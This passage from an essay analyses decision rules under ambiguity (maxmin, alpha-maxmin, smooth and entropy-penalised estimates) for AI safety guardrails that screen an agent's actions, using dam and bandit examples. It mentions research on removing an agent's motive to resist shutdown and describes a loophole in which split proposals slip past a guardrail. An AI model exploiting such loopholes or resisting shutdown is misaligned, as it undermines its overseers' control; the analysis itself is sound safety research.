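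Bewley's inertia still favours the status quo here, since it doesn't require the status quo to be safe or constant. The repair is better under models A and B but refusal is better under C, so the judgement is not unanimous and the status quo stands. However, the status quo isn't always clear. If an AI agent already runs the dam and makes such repairs every week, blocking one is the departure from routine.

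Frick and colleagues also discuss a more conservative rule, which accepts a new option only if its worst case is at least as good as the default's best case. If refusal is the default, the rule rejects the repair, because the repair's worst case is −3.00 and refusal's best case is 0. If the repair is the default, the rule rejects refusal, because refusal's worst case is −2.85 and the repair's best case is 0.80. Making the rule stricter therefore only makes the choice depend more on which option is labelled the default.

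A more practical answer is to make the default safe. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that switching off an aircraft's autopilot is manageable because a qualified pilot is present, and that a system without a human operator can be built to enter a fail-safe state. They are writing about shutdown commands, but the same preparation would help a guardrail. If engineers can lower the reservoir whenever the guardrail blocks a repair, refusal is close to a constant act and the axiom of caution applies again. Without such preparations, the axiom does not support refusing.

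### Tolerating small losses

Savochkin (2014), in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, proposes a rule that also starts from a safe default but does not end in maxmin. It has two stages. The person first discards every option f that does too badly against the default d under some plausible distribution q, keeping only those for which

E_q[u(f)] ≥ k(q) × E_q[u(d)] for every plausible q.

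The person then chooses, from the remaining options, the one with the highest expected utility under their leading distribution. The tolerance k(q) lies between 0 and 1. At k(q) = 0.95, the person accepts a loss of up to 5% relative to the default if q is right, and at k(q) = 0 they ignore q. The default always passes. This procedure resembles a guardrail that screens an agent's possible actions, after which the agent chooses the one it prefers among those that pass.

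The rule requires the worst outcome to have utility 0, so we add 19 to every utility in the original three-model example. Harm then has utility 0, nothing happening has 19 and the benefit has 20. Refusal has expected utility 19, and an action with harm probability p has expected utility 20(1 − p). The action therefore passes under model q when p is at most 1 − 0.95k(q).

| Tolerance k(q) | Highest permitted risk under q |
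|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 |

Each model can therefore have its own threshold. If the designers set k at 1 for models A and B but at 0.80 for the less probable model C, the action passes, and an agent that uses the posterior average then takes it, since 19.36 is more than 19. In one of Savochkin's examples, k falls gradually to zero as a distribution gets further from the leading one. A guardrail that used posterior weights in a similar way would avoid the sharp cut-off at η, where a model goes from being enough to block an action to having no effect. But it would lose the simple guarantee that, whenever the true model is in the set, no permitted action has a true risk above c.

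Savochkin's rule compares each option with the default under the same distribution, whereas maxmin may evaluate each option under a different one. The rule still does not solve the dam problem, because it treats the default, refusal, as safe without testing it. The repair is worse than refusal by 3.00 under model C, while refusal is worse than the repair by 3.45 under model B. With a tolerance of 0.95 for every model, the rule rejects the repair because of the smaller loss but permits refusal despite the larger one.

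### Leaving the ranking incomplete

A guardrail could also leave unranked pairs as they are. It would permit an action that every plausible model favours, reject one that every plausible model disfavours, and refer any other to a person. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews reasons for modelling the preferences of people and artificial agents this way, and some recent work on AI safety treats incomplete preferences as a requirement.

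Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a human, who then allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it has to learn from the human's choices. If the human makes no mistakes and the robot is uncertain about the human's preferences, deferring is always optimal, because the human will pick the better option. If the human sometimes errs and the robot is certain about the preferences, deferring is never optimal.

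People who train AI systems often ask human raters which of two answers is better without letting them reply that the two are incomparable, so the data do not record incomplete preferences. A rater with two competing values may weigh them a little differently each time, and so appear to make random mistakes despite being perfectly rational. A robot that is certain of what this person wants then has no reason to defer. If raters can report that options are incomparable, they no longer appear to make these mistakes, and deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives.

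This argument concerns conflicting values rather than the conflicting probabilities that Bewley's rule addresses. Benavoli and colleagues defend ordinary Bayesian learning with precise probabilities, so their results are a reason to defer but not to use a credal set.

But deferring is also valuable in the original three-model example. Suppose a human reviewer could find out which model is true. They would permit the action under A and B and reject it under C, for an average utility of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.66. Acting at once has an average utility of 0.36, and refusing has 0. Even a Bayesian who is content to act on the average would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.30 in utility to get the review. The review would add nothing if the reviewer had no more information than the guardrail.

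Research on shutdown uses incomplete preferences for a different purpose, which is to remove one motive an agent might have for resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they would not prefer a longer run to a shorter one. In simple grid worlds, the agents learned to be nearly as useful as possible while randomising among the available lengths. The forum post *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* explains that the agent must not mind when probability shifts between histories with different shutdown times, which in general requires it to have no ranking between them.

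Randomising suits an agent that should be neutral about when it stops, but it would be a poor way for a guardrail to resolve disagreement. A coin toss between permitting and rejecting the action would carry a 0.10 risk of harm under model C, twice the threshold. Deferring to someone well informed is better if they can answer in time. Until they do, the guardrail is in effect rejecting the action, and the fault at the dam remains.

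## Alpha-maxmin: weighing the worst case against the best

A designer who finds the axiom of caution too strict can give some weight to the best case as well. Alpha-maxmin scores an act f as

α × min E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) × max E_P[u(f)], over all P in K,

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is maxmin, and at α = 0 only the best case counts. For a guardrail, the estimated probability of harm becomes α times the upper probability plus 1 − α times the lower. In the three-model example that is 0.20α + 0.01(1 − α).

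| α | Estimated probability of harm | Verdict at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Reject |
| 0.75 | 0.1525 | Reject |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | Reject |
| 0.25 | 0.0575 | Reject |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | Permit |
| 0 | 0.01 | Permit |

The guardrail permits the action only if α is below about 0.21. The Bayesian average of 0.032 corresponds to an α of about 0.12, so α = 0.5 isn't neutral here. It gives a probability of harm more than three times the Bayesian average.

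### Hurwicz and complete ignorance

Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in February 1951, in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he intended it for decisions where the evidence is too sparse to assign any probabilities. His version therefore averages the best and worst utilities over the states themselves, which is equivalent to letting K contain every distribution.

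Later that year Hurwicz showed that a few assumptions are enough to imply that only the best and worst cases matter. Besides transitivity and a weak dominance condition, he assumed that the ranking of options doesn't depend on which states receive which utilities. He also assumed that merging two states doesn't change the ranking if each option under comparison has the same utility in both.

With three states, an act can be written as a list of three utilities. The acts (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are each constant over the first two states. Merging those states leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally good because they differ only in which state gets which utility. For the same reason, (1, 1, 0) is as good as (0, 1, 1), so (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are equally good. By dominance, every act (0, x, 1) with x between 0 and 1 is as good as both, so the middle utility makes no difference.

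This is uncomfortable because (0, 1, 1) is better than (0, 0, 1) in one state and worse in none. Requiring such an improvement to count would contradict the other assumptions. The guardrail therefore gives the same estimate to an action with risks of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.20 under the three models as to one with risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. Maxmin also gives them the same estimate. The reshuffling assumption is also hard to defend for a guardrail that has a posterior, because it treats a model with a weight of 0.6 like one with a weight of 0.1.

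Hurwicz's result covers any rule that depends only on the two extremes. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) credits the mathematician John Milnor with finding axioms for the weighted average in particular.

### Giving up uncertainty aversion

Alpha-maxmin keeps certainty independence, monotonicity and the other basic axioms of maxmin, but it can violate uncertainty aversion when α is below 1. Suppose drugs c and d are both dangerous under model 3 but differ in safety under the other two models, and K contains every weighting of the three models.

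| Option | Harm under model 1 | Harm under model 2 | Harm under model 3 | Estimate at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug c | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Drug d | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Fair coin toss between c and d | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.1625 |

The toss leaves the worst case unchanged and lowers the best case. Uncertainty aversion requires the toss to be at least as good as either drug, but here it is worse.

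Dropping the axiom allows for people who avoid ambiguity in some situations and seek it in others. Hill (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, cites Ellsberg's remark that many people would rather bet on a colour from the unknown urn if the urns contain ten colours instead of two. If the unknown urn could have any composition, a bet on one colour scores 1 − α however many colours there are. With α between 0.5 and 0.9, that is worse than an even chance but better than one in ten, so a single α can explain why someone avoids the unknown urn with two colours and prefers it with ten.

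The same α implies that people should avoid the unknown odds when they face an even chance of a loss, but in the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, most subjects who weren't neutral chose them.

### How much ambiguity, and how much dislike of it?

Alpha-maxmin is attractive mainly because it seems to separate how much ambiguity there is, which K describes, from how much the person dislikes it, which α describes. The designers of a guardrail could then set the plausibility threshold η by the evidence alone and express their caution through α. Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang (2023), in *Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility*, report a clean separation in a special case of the rule, and their experiments support its prediction that ambiguity aversion stays constant across sources of uncertainty.

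In general, however, a person's choices don't reveal both α and the range of probabilities they consider possible. Suppose one agent has α = 0.75 and thinks the probability of harm lies between 0 and 0.4, while another has α = 1 and thinks it lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

- For an act that is worse if the harm occurs, the mild pessimist uses a harm probability of 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.3. The full pessimist uses the top of the narrower range, also 0.3.
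- For an act that is better if the harm occurs, such as buying insurance, the mild pessimist uses 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The full pessimist uses the bottom of the range, also 0.1.

With two states, the only other acts are constant ones, so the two agents always make the same choice. From their choices we can infer only the midpoint of the range, which is 0.2 for both, and its width multiplied by 2α − 1, which is also 0.2 for both. Any α from 0.75 to 1 fits these values with a suitable width, but a lower α would require the range to include negative probabilities.

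Frick and colleagues, extending a result of Marciano Siniscalchi's, work out which pairs of α and K give the same choices for any finite number of states. One can tell from choices whether α is above or below one half, but a range of values on that side may fit, and its width depends on the case. If a guardrail applies the pure worst-case rule to probabilities from 0.01 to 0.20, its choices fit only an α of at least 0.95, because a lower α would require a range of probabilities that extends below zero.

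Two agents who agree on everything today may also disagree tomorrow. An example from Frick and colleagues has three states, and we can let state 1 be the one where the harm occurs. One agent has α = 0.75 and the other has α = 1, and each agent's set K contains all mixtures of two distributions.

| | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of K | (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) and (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
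| Estimated harm | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Range of harm once state 3 is ruled out | 2/7 to 10/11 | 1/2 to 4/5 |
| New estimate | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The agents start with identical preferences. After learning that state 3 is false, each applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in K, and their estimates now differ. So without knowing K, we can't tell from a person's present choices what they should do when evidence arrives.

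Much of this is not a problem for the designers of a guardrail, because they choose K and α themselves. For a similar reason, *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts alpha-maxmin, which takes the set directly as an input and needs no prior or penalty function on it. The problem is more serious for an outside auditor who sees only the guardrail's verdicts, or for engineers who try to learn the right amount of caution from the choices of human overseers. An overseer who seems to want α = 1 may instead have a lower α and a larger K.

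### Attempts to fix the set

One approach is to derive K from the person's choices first and then infer α. *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2004) defines a preference for f over g as unambiguous if mixing both with the same third act never reverses it. These preferences correspond to a set of distributions, which the paper interprets as the ambiguity the person perceives. The paper also gives axioms under which the person applies alpha-maxmin to that set.

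However, Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The α-MEU model*, proved that with finitely many states the axioms allow only α = 0 or α = 1. The two agents above illustrate the problem. Because they make the same choices, the method must assign both the same set, from 0.1 to 0.3, which is correct for the full pessimist but too narrow for the mild pessimist. With infinitely many states, the axioms can hold for intermediate values of α, but this is little help to a guardrail with a short list of plausible models.

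Frick and colleagues derive K from the unanimity ranking instead, and need only one condition to connect that ranking with the final choices. For a guardrail, the condition is that an action ranks at least as high as another if neither its highest nor its lowest probability of harm is greater. Together with the standard axioms for each ranking, this yields alpha-maxmin, and both K and α are unique unless K contains a single distribution. The condition has the same weakness as Hurwicz's rule, because two actions with the same highest and lowest probabilities of harm must rank equally, whatever the models in between predict. One also has to observe the unanimity ranking. Frick and colleagues mention doing this by charging a small fee for the option to revise a choice later, on the idea that people won't pay if they are confident.

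Hill instead compares acts with options whose probabilities are stated as a range. Suppose you tell both agents that another action does harm with a probability between 0 and 0.4, and that nothing more is known. The mild pessimist considers this action as good as the original, whether the bet is on the harm or against it. The full pessimist considers it worse either way, and would consider the two equally good only if the stated range were 0.1 to 0.3. This does distinguish the agents, provided that people feel the same way about a stated range as about their own vague evidence.

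None of these approaches gives axioms on ordinary choices alone that work for a general K and a finite number of states. *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (Hartmann, 2023) does so for every α except one half, by weakening uncertainty aversion and strengthening monotonicity. Both changes involve complementary acts, which give the same result in every state when mixed half and half. Under the weakened axiom, mixing two acts may make things worse as long as mixing their complements improves things enough to compensate. The complements of drugs c and d have risks of (0.20, 0.10, 0) and (0.10, 0.20, 0). At α = 0.75, a coin toss between these complements lowers the estimate by 0.0375, three times the 0.0125 by which the toss between c and d raised it. The axiom requires a ratio of at least α/(1 − α), which is 3 here.

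If f is better than g in every state, then g's complement is better than f's. Under the stronger monotonicity axiom, neither improvement may be worth more than α/(1 − α) times the other to a person. As α falls towards one half, this axiom gets stricter and the mixing axiom gets looser. Hartmann's earlier version, *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (2021), uses this to show that the values of α that fit a person's choices always form a closed interval, like the one from 0.75 to 1 above.

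The result excludes an α of one half because Hartmann's proof divides by 2α − 1. The proof recovers an act's worst case from the act's score and the score of its mirror image, which has every utility's sign reversed. At one half the two scores contain the same information, so they don't determine the worst case. Setting α to one half in the axioms doesn't work either, because with three states, a person who ranks acts by their second-best outcome satisfies the resulting conditions but isn't following alpha-maxmin.

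Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues (2024) focus more on what α means in *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves*. They derive alpha-maxmin as a weighted compromise between two selves within one person, each with its own preferences. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) derives the selves from the comparisons on which they agree. On this view, α is the weight given to the pessimistic self. This is a plausible account of a person with conflicting attitudes, but it doesn't explain why a safety committee should give weight to a view that always assumes the most reassuring model.

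### What could justify an α below 1?

With α below 1, the estimate is no longer an upper bound on the true probability of harm. If model C is true in the three-model example, the risk is 0.20, and every α below 1 gives a lower estimate.

Alpha-maxmin still gives a weaker guarantee. The lowest probability of harm can't be negative, so the estimate is at least α times the highest. If the guardrail permits an action, the highest probability is therefore at most c/α, and the true probability is also at most c/α as long as the true model is in K. With c = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the true risk of a permitted action could be as high as 0.10.

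But a designer who is willing to accept 0.10 could keep the worst-case rule and raise the threshold to 0.10. The two guardrails then give the same verdict whenever the best case is a risk of zero. When even the most reassuring model predicts some harm, alpha-maxmin is stricter. So besides loosening the threshold, α makes the verdict depend on the most reassuring model.

The most optimistic plausible model is a strange one to rely on, because its low estimate may reflect only ignorance. Suppose the plausible models put an action's risk between 0.03 and 0.14. With a weight of α = 0.25 on the worst case, the estimate is 0.0575 and the guardrail rejects the action. Then somebody adds a model that leaves out the mechanism behind the harm and so gives the harm a probability of 0. If this model fits the past data well enough to count as plausible, the estimate falls to 0.035 and the guardrail permits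 the action, although nobody has learned anything about the danger. A worst-case bound would stay at 0.14, because adding a model can never lower it.

More data might not remove the ignorant model either. In the tampering example of Bengio and colleagues, this model equates harm with recorded harm. Until the record failed, it would keep supplying a best case in which tampering is harmless.

If the designers think K is too wide because its worst member, C, is too extreme to take seriously, they should say why and remove C rather than lower α. For a single action's risk, using an α of 0.75 on the range from 0.01 to 0.20 is equivalent to using the pure worst-case rule on a range from 0.0575 to 0.1525. This narrower range excludes the predictions of A, B and C, so it is hard to see what evidence would support it.

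The best argument for an α below 1 comes from cases where refusing is dangerous too. The two worst cases can then be nearly equal, and it seems perverse to ignore everything else when they are. In the dam example, maxmin ranks refusal slightly above the repair, because refusal's worst case is −2.85 and the repair's is −3.00. The repair's best case is 0.80 and refusal's is 0, so alpha-maxmin ranks the repair higher for any α below about 0.84, as averaging does.

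Even there, the best case is a poor summary of everything other than the worst case. The repair's best case deserves some weight because it comes from model A, which has a posterior weight of 0.6, but alpha-maxmin would count it just as much if A had barely passed the plausibility threshold. Ellsberg's rule, which mixes the worst case with a best estimate, handles this better. If the ignorant model had a posterior weight of 0.01, adding it would lower the posterior average by only 1%, but it lowered the alpha-maxmin estimate by more than a third.

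## Smooth ambiguity and entropy penalties: from the average to the worst case

Maxmin and alpha-maxmin both ignore the weight of each model in the credal set. Other theories use the weights but give pessimistic models more influence than a Bayesian average does.

### The smooth model

The best known of these theories comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. It scores an act f as

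Σ wᵢ · φ(EUᵢ(f)), summed over all models i,

where wᵢ is the weight of model i, EUᵢ(f) is the expected utility of f if model i is true, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this ranks acts by the ordinary Bayesian average. If φ is concave, so that it flattens out as it rises, a drop in expected utility under one model hurts the score more than an equal gain under an equally weighted model helps it. The person then prefers acts on which the models agree.

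Under the axioms, a person maximises expected utility both for bets with known odds and for bets on which model is true, possibly with a different utility function for each. A further axiom connects the two kinds of bet. For each model, some sure amount is as good as the act under that model's odds, and the person must value the act like a bet that pays this amount if the model is true. The function φ then measures how much more cautious the person is about which model is true than about known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed, but trusts this guess less than a 20% chance in a lottery and so treats it more cautiously. The designers of a guardrail could take the same attitude to posterior weights that depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

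A bet on which model is true may be impossible to settle. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that bets on any verifiable events will do, provided that each event would lead the person to adopt a particular model's odds. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) avoids such bets and derives the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts. It studies the case in which the person believes that data can eventually reveal the true model. The tampering example of Bengio and colleagues doesn't fit this case, because its two models predict the same observations until the record fails.

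The smooth model keeps the sure-thing principle across models but not within them. If two actions carry the same risk under model A, then A adds the same term to both scores, so the terms cancel. Under maxmin, A's effect need not cancel. In the three-colour urn, however, a prize on yellow is added inside φ. For any mix of balls, the prize raises the expected utility of the bets on black and on red by the same amount, but it can raise their scores by different amounts. A concave φ therefore allows the Ellsberg choices.

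### An exponential estimate of harm

Suppose adding the same amount of utility to two acts in every state never changes which one a person prefers. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that φ must then be linear or exponential. The ambiguity-averse exponential is φ(x) = −e^(−θx)/θ, where a higher θ means more aversion.

As before, let harm have utility 0 and no harm utility 1, so that an action with harm probability hᵢ under model i has expected utility 1 − hᵢ. Its score is −(e^(−θ)/θ) · Σ wᵢ exp(θhᵢ). A lottery with a known harm probability r scores −(e^(−θ)/θ) · exp(θr). The two are equally good when

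r = (1/θ) log Σ wᵢ exp(θhᵢ),

which a guardrail can use as its estimate of harm. In the three-model example it gives these results:

| θ | Estimated probability of harm | Verdict at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.032 | Permit |
| 1 | 0.034 | Permit |
| 5 | 0.042 | Permit |
| 10 | 0.057 | Reject |
| 20 | 0.095 | Reject |
| 100 | 0.177 | Reject |
| no limit | 0.200 | Reject |

The verdict changes near θ = 7.85. For small θ, the estimate is roughly the average plus θ/2 times the variance of the models' predictions, so disagreement among the models raises it. Unlike the penalty for disagreement that violated monotonicity, the estimate never falls when a model's harm probability rises. For large θ, the term with the highest harm probability dominates the sum. Klibanoff and colleagues show more generally that the smooth model approaches maxmin as ambiguity aversion grows without limit.

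### Reweighting the models at a price

The same estimate has a second interpretation. Imagine an adversary who may replace the weights w with any other weights q to make the action look dangerous, but who pays a penalty for moving away from w. The penalty is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, divided by θ:

estimate = max over q of [ Σ qᵢhᵢ − (1/θ) Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/wᵢ) ].

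To see why, let Z = Σ wᵢ exp(θhᵢ) and define tilted weights tᵢ = wᵢ exp(θhᵢ)/Z. The bracket then equals (1/θ) log Z minus 1/θ times the relative entropy of q from t. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore maximizes the bracket by choosing q = t, which gives (1/θ) log Z, the exponential estimate.

In the three-model example with θ = 10, the adversary raises C's weight from 0.10 to about 0.42. The average harm under the new weights is 0.091, the penalty is 0.034, and the difference is 0.057. A larger θ lowers the penalty for a given change in weights.

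The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced this kind of penalty for people who have one reference model but don't fully trust it. Their multiplier preferences rank an act by its lowest expected utility over all distributions, after adding a relative-entropy penalty for distance from the reference. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, allow other penalties too. Their variational preferences rank acts by

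min over all p of [ E_p[u(f)] + cost(p) ].

Maxmin is the special case in which the cost is zero inside K and infinite outside it.

Variational preferences satisfy all the maxmin axioms except certainty independence. They satisfy only a weaker version of it, which König-Kersting and colleagues tested. When two acts are each mixed with the same constant act, changing the weights can change which is preferred, so caution can depend on the size of the stakes.

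### Stakes and the choice of θ

The exponential estimate depends on θ multiplied by the size of the stakes. With θ = 10, making the harm ten times as bad raises the estimate from 0.057 to 0.177, the same as raising θ to 100. Making the harm a tenth as bad lowers the estimate to 0.034, close to the average. This rule describes Ellsberg's cautious person, who worries more when the stakes are high, better than maxmin does.

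Ellsberg's bets also help show how cautious θ = 7.85 is. Suppose someone gives equal weight to every possible mix in the unknown urn, and finds it as good as a known urn with 49 winning balls out of 100. If the prize has utility 1, this person's θ is about 0.24. Using that θ in the three-model example, without adjusting for stakes, gives an estimate of 0.0324, so the guardrail permits the action. With θ = 7.85, the person would accept a known urn with only 26 winning balls in place of the unknown one. But if the harm is about 33 times as bad as missing the $100 prize, a θ of 0.24 for the bet becomes about 7.85 for the harm. This extrapolates a long way from bets on coloured balls, and a designer should be wary of it.

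Dependence on the stakes also creates a loophole. Suppose a guardrail with θ = 10 adds up its estimates for related proposals. An agent proposes to act if a coin lands heads, and separately proposes to act if the same coin lands tails. Each proposal has an estimate of 0.021, so the total is 0.042, below the threshold. Together the proposals make the action certain, and the estimate for the certain action is 0.057. The exponential rule therefore violates the fourth axiom of Artzner and colleagues, that the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks. Worst-case bounds of 0.10 for each half would add up to the full 0.20. The guardrail has to evaluate the combined plan to close the loophole.

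### Can the estimate serve as a safety bound?

The exponential estimate can be lower than the true risk, but only by a limited amount. The sum is at least as large as any single term in it, so for every model i

estimate ≥ hᵢ − (1/θ) log(1/wᵢ).

The result behind Bengio and colleagues' guarantee implies that a true model with a prior weight of 0.01 keeps a posterior weight of at least 0.0005 with at least 95% probability. When it does, the true risk exceeds the estimate by at most 7.6/θ. At θ = 10 this margin is 0.76, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.01 would require a θ of 760.

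Very improbable models dominate the estimate long before that. Suppose we add a fourth model, with a weight of one in a million, that predicts certain harm from every action. At θ = 10, the estimate rises only from 0.057 to 0.058. At θ = 20, it rises from 0.095 to 0.31, and at θ = 760 it is 0.98. A worst-case rule with η just below 0.0005 would exclude this model and keep its guarantee. So a sharp cut-off works better than a large θ for designers who want a guarantee.

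With a moderate θ, the designers also don't have to worry about how finely they have divided the models. Splitting C into ten variants of weight 0.01 removed it from the plausible set at η = 0.05, but the ten variants together add exactly as much to the exponential sum as C did.

### Weight times harm

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that uses the weights and has no cut-off. The true model's harm probability equals its weight times its harm probability, divided by its weight. Since that weight is at least δ times the prior weight with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is then at most

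(largest value of wᵢhᵢ over all models) ÷ (δ × prior weight of the true model).

In the three-model example, model C has the largest product, 0.020. With equal prior weights and δ = 0.05, the divisor is 1/60 and the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative in this example because no probability exceeds 1. The advantage of this type of bound is that it requires only an estimate of the posterior, which is much easier than finding the models that pass the plausibility test.

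A similar product appears in statistics. Cattaneo (2005), in *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions*, proposes choosing the decision with the smallest value of

max over models of (plausibility × loss).

Plausibility here is the probability of the data under the model, multiplied by a prior plausibility if one is available. Only ratios of plausibilities matter, so the result ranks decisions but doesn't bound the probability of harm. Plausibilities don't have to add up to 1. If C is split into ten variants that fit the data equally well, each can be as plausible as C was, but their posterior weights must add up to C's 0.1.

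Cattaneo's rule needs losses that are never negative. Regret, the utility lost by not choosing the best option under a given model, is one such loss. Permitting the action has regrets of 0, 0 and 3.00 under A, B and C, and rejecting it has regrets of 0.80, 0.60 and 0. With the posterior weights as plausibilities, the largest product of plausibility and regret is 0.30 for permitting and 0.48 for rejecting, so the rule permits the action.

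If C's weight were 0.2, with A and B sharing the rest two to one, the products would be 0.60 and about 0.43, and the rule would reject the action. But adding 1 to every loss would change the products to 0.80 and 0.96, and the rule would permit the action again. Cattaneo accepts that adding a constant can change the result because he treats only ratios of losses as meaningful. Utilities have no natural zero, so someone who starts from them must first decide how to turn them into losses.

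Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, give each distribution a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 and discard those below a cut-off. They rank an act by

min over the remaining p of E_p[u(f)] ÷ confidence(p),

where the worst possible consequence has utility 0. Dividing by a low confidence makes a bad expected utility look better, so a doubtful model has less influence on the minimum. In the unknown urn, for instance, confidence might be highest for an even split and fall off on either side. In one of their examples, a cut-off of 0.75 keeps every share of red from 0.25 to 0.75. A bet on red is then as good as a known one-in-three chance, while maxmin over the same range would value it at 0.25.

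This rule resembles the weight-times-harm rule but can give the opposite result. Let each model's confidence be its posterior weight divided by the largest weight, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.17, and suppose all three models pass the cut-off. The probabilities of no harm are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80, and dividing them by confidence gives 0.99, 1.96 and 4.80. The minimum is model A's 0.99, so the estimated harm is 0.01, even lower than the Bayesian average. Model C would affect the result only if its confidence were above about 0.81. Chateauneuf and Faro suggest, for future research, an extension that multiplies losses by confidence instead of dividing gains by it, which would make the two rules agree.

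Chateauneuf and Faro also weaken certainty independence. Under maxmin, adding a constant to every utility of an act adds that constant to the act's value, and multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies the value by that number. Variational preferences keep the first property, while Chateauneuf and Faro's confidence functions keep the second. Suppose an act that pays 1 or 4 in utility is as good as a sure 2. Mixing the act half and half with a sure 2 gives an act that pays 1.5 or 3. Maxmin requires this mixed act to be exactly as good as a sure 2, whereas confidence functions allow the person to prefer it. The multiplication property seems more useful for a guardrail, because an action with a 90% chance of cancellation then gets a tenth of the original estimate.

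### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared averaging with their own rules in the exploding bandit, their ten-action game with a hidden string. Each action, or "arm", has a visible string, and its average reward is the number of positions where both the visible and hidden strings have a one. Actual rewards vary randomly around this average. The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The agent chooses at random among the permitted arms, favouring those from which it expects more reward.

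The experiment ran for 10,000 episodes and recorded deaths (explosions) and rewards at several rejection thresholds. For comparison, it included a cheating guardrail with access to the hidden string.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at a low threshold, but high at c = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging at larger c |
| Averaging | Zero at a low threshold, frequent at a higher one | Generally lower than with cheating at larger c |
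| Worst case, η near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
| Worst case, middling η | Similar to averaging, sometimes higher or lower | Similar to averaging, sometimes higher or lower |
| Worst case, η near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths reduce it at c = 0.1 |

The researchers also tested their simpler rule for independent data, which uses the single model with the largest product of weight and harm probability. This rule was about as conservative as the worst-case rule with a low η, although its theorem doesn't apply to this game.

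The worst-case theorem doesn't support the higher settings of η here either. It guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − η/(prior weight of the true model). Each string has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so this lower limit is negative, and guarantees nothing, once η exceeds about 0.001. The theorem therefore can't account for any safety the rule provides at η = 0.1.

The game also favours averaging, because it draws the hidden string from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior. The average is then the correct probability of an explosion given what the agent has seen, so about one in ten actions with an average of 10% would explode. The main argument for caution is that the prior may be wrong. Since the prior is always correct in this experiment, the results can't show whether the worst-case rule protects against a bad one. To test this, the researchers would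 have to draw the strings from a distribution the agent didn't expect, or leave the true string off its list.

### How far from expected utility?

Rules that use the weights also treat small exposures differently from maxmin. Ilut and Schneider (2022), in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, explain that the loss in utility from ambiguity can be proportional to the exposure under maxmin, whereas under the smooth and multiplier models it shrinks faster than the exposure does. If an ambiguous investment has a positive average return but a negative return under some models, an investor with smooth preferences will always buy a little of it. A maxmin investor may buy none, which resembles the inertia that Bewley had to assume.

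Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, measure how badly a person's preferences violate independence as the stakes rise. They show that if the violations grow slowly enough, some expected utility function stays close to those preferences. Their theorem doesn't cover maxmin, because doubling the stakes doubles the violation.

It does cover two versions of the smooth model, one of which uses φ(z) = z − e^(−z) for payoffs of zero or more. Because e^(−z) is at most 1 for these payoffs, the score stays within 1 of the ordinary average, even when the payoffs are in the millions. Someone with this φ is averse to ambiguity when the stakes are low and almost neutral when they are high. The designers of a guardrail would presumably want the reverse, which the exponential rule provides. Under that rule, however, expected utility with the average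 probabilities is a poor approximation when the stakes are highest.

### When every model is wrong

All the rules so far assume that one of the models is correct. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes ambiguity about which model is correct from misspecification, the possibility that none of them is. The thesis builds on axioms that Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci published in 2026. In their theory, a person also considers distributions near each model, with a penalty that increases with distance from the model. A person who accepts the axiom of caution then takes the worst result across the models, while one who doesn't may combine the results in another way, such as averaging them.

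With relative entropy as the cost, a harm probability of h under one model becomes

(1/κ) log(1 − h + h·e^κ),

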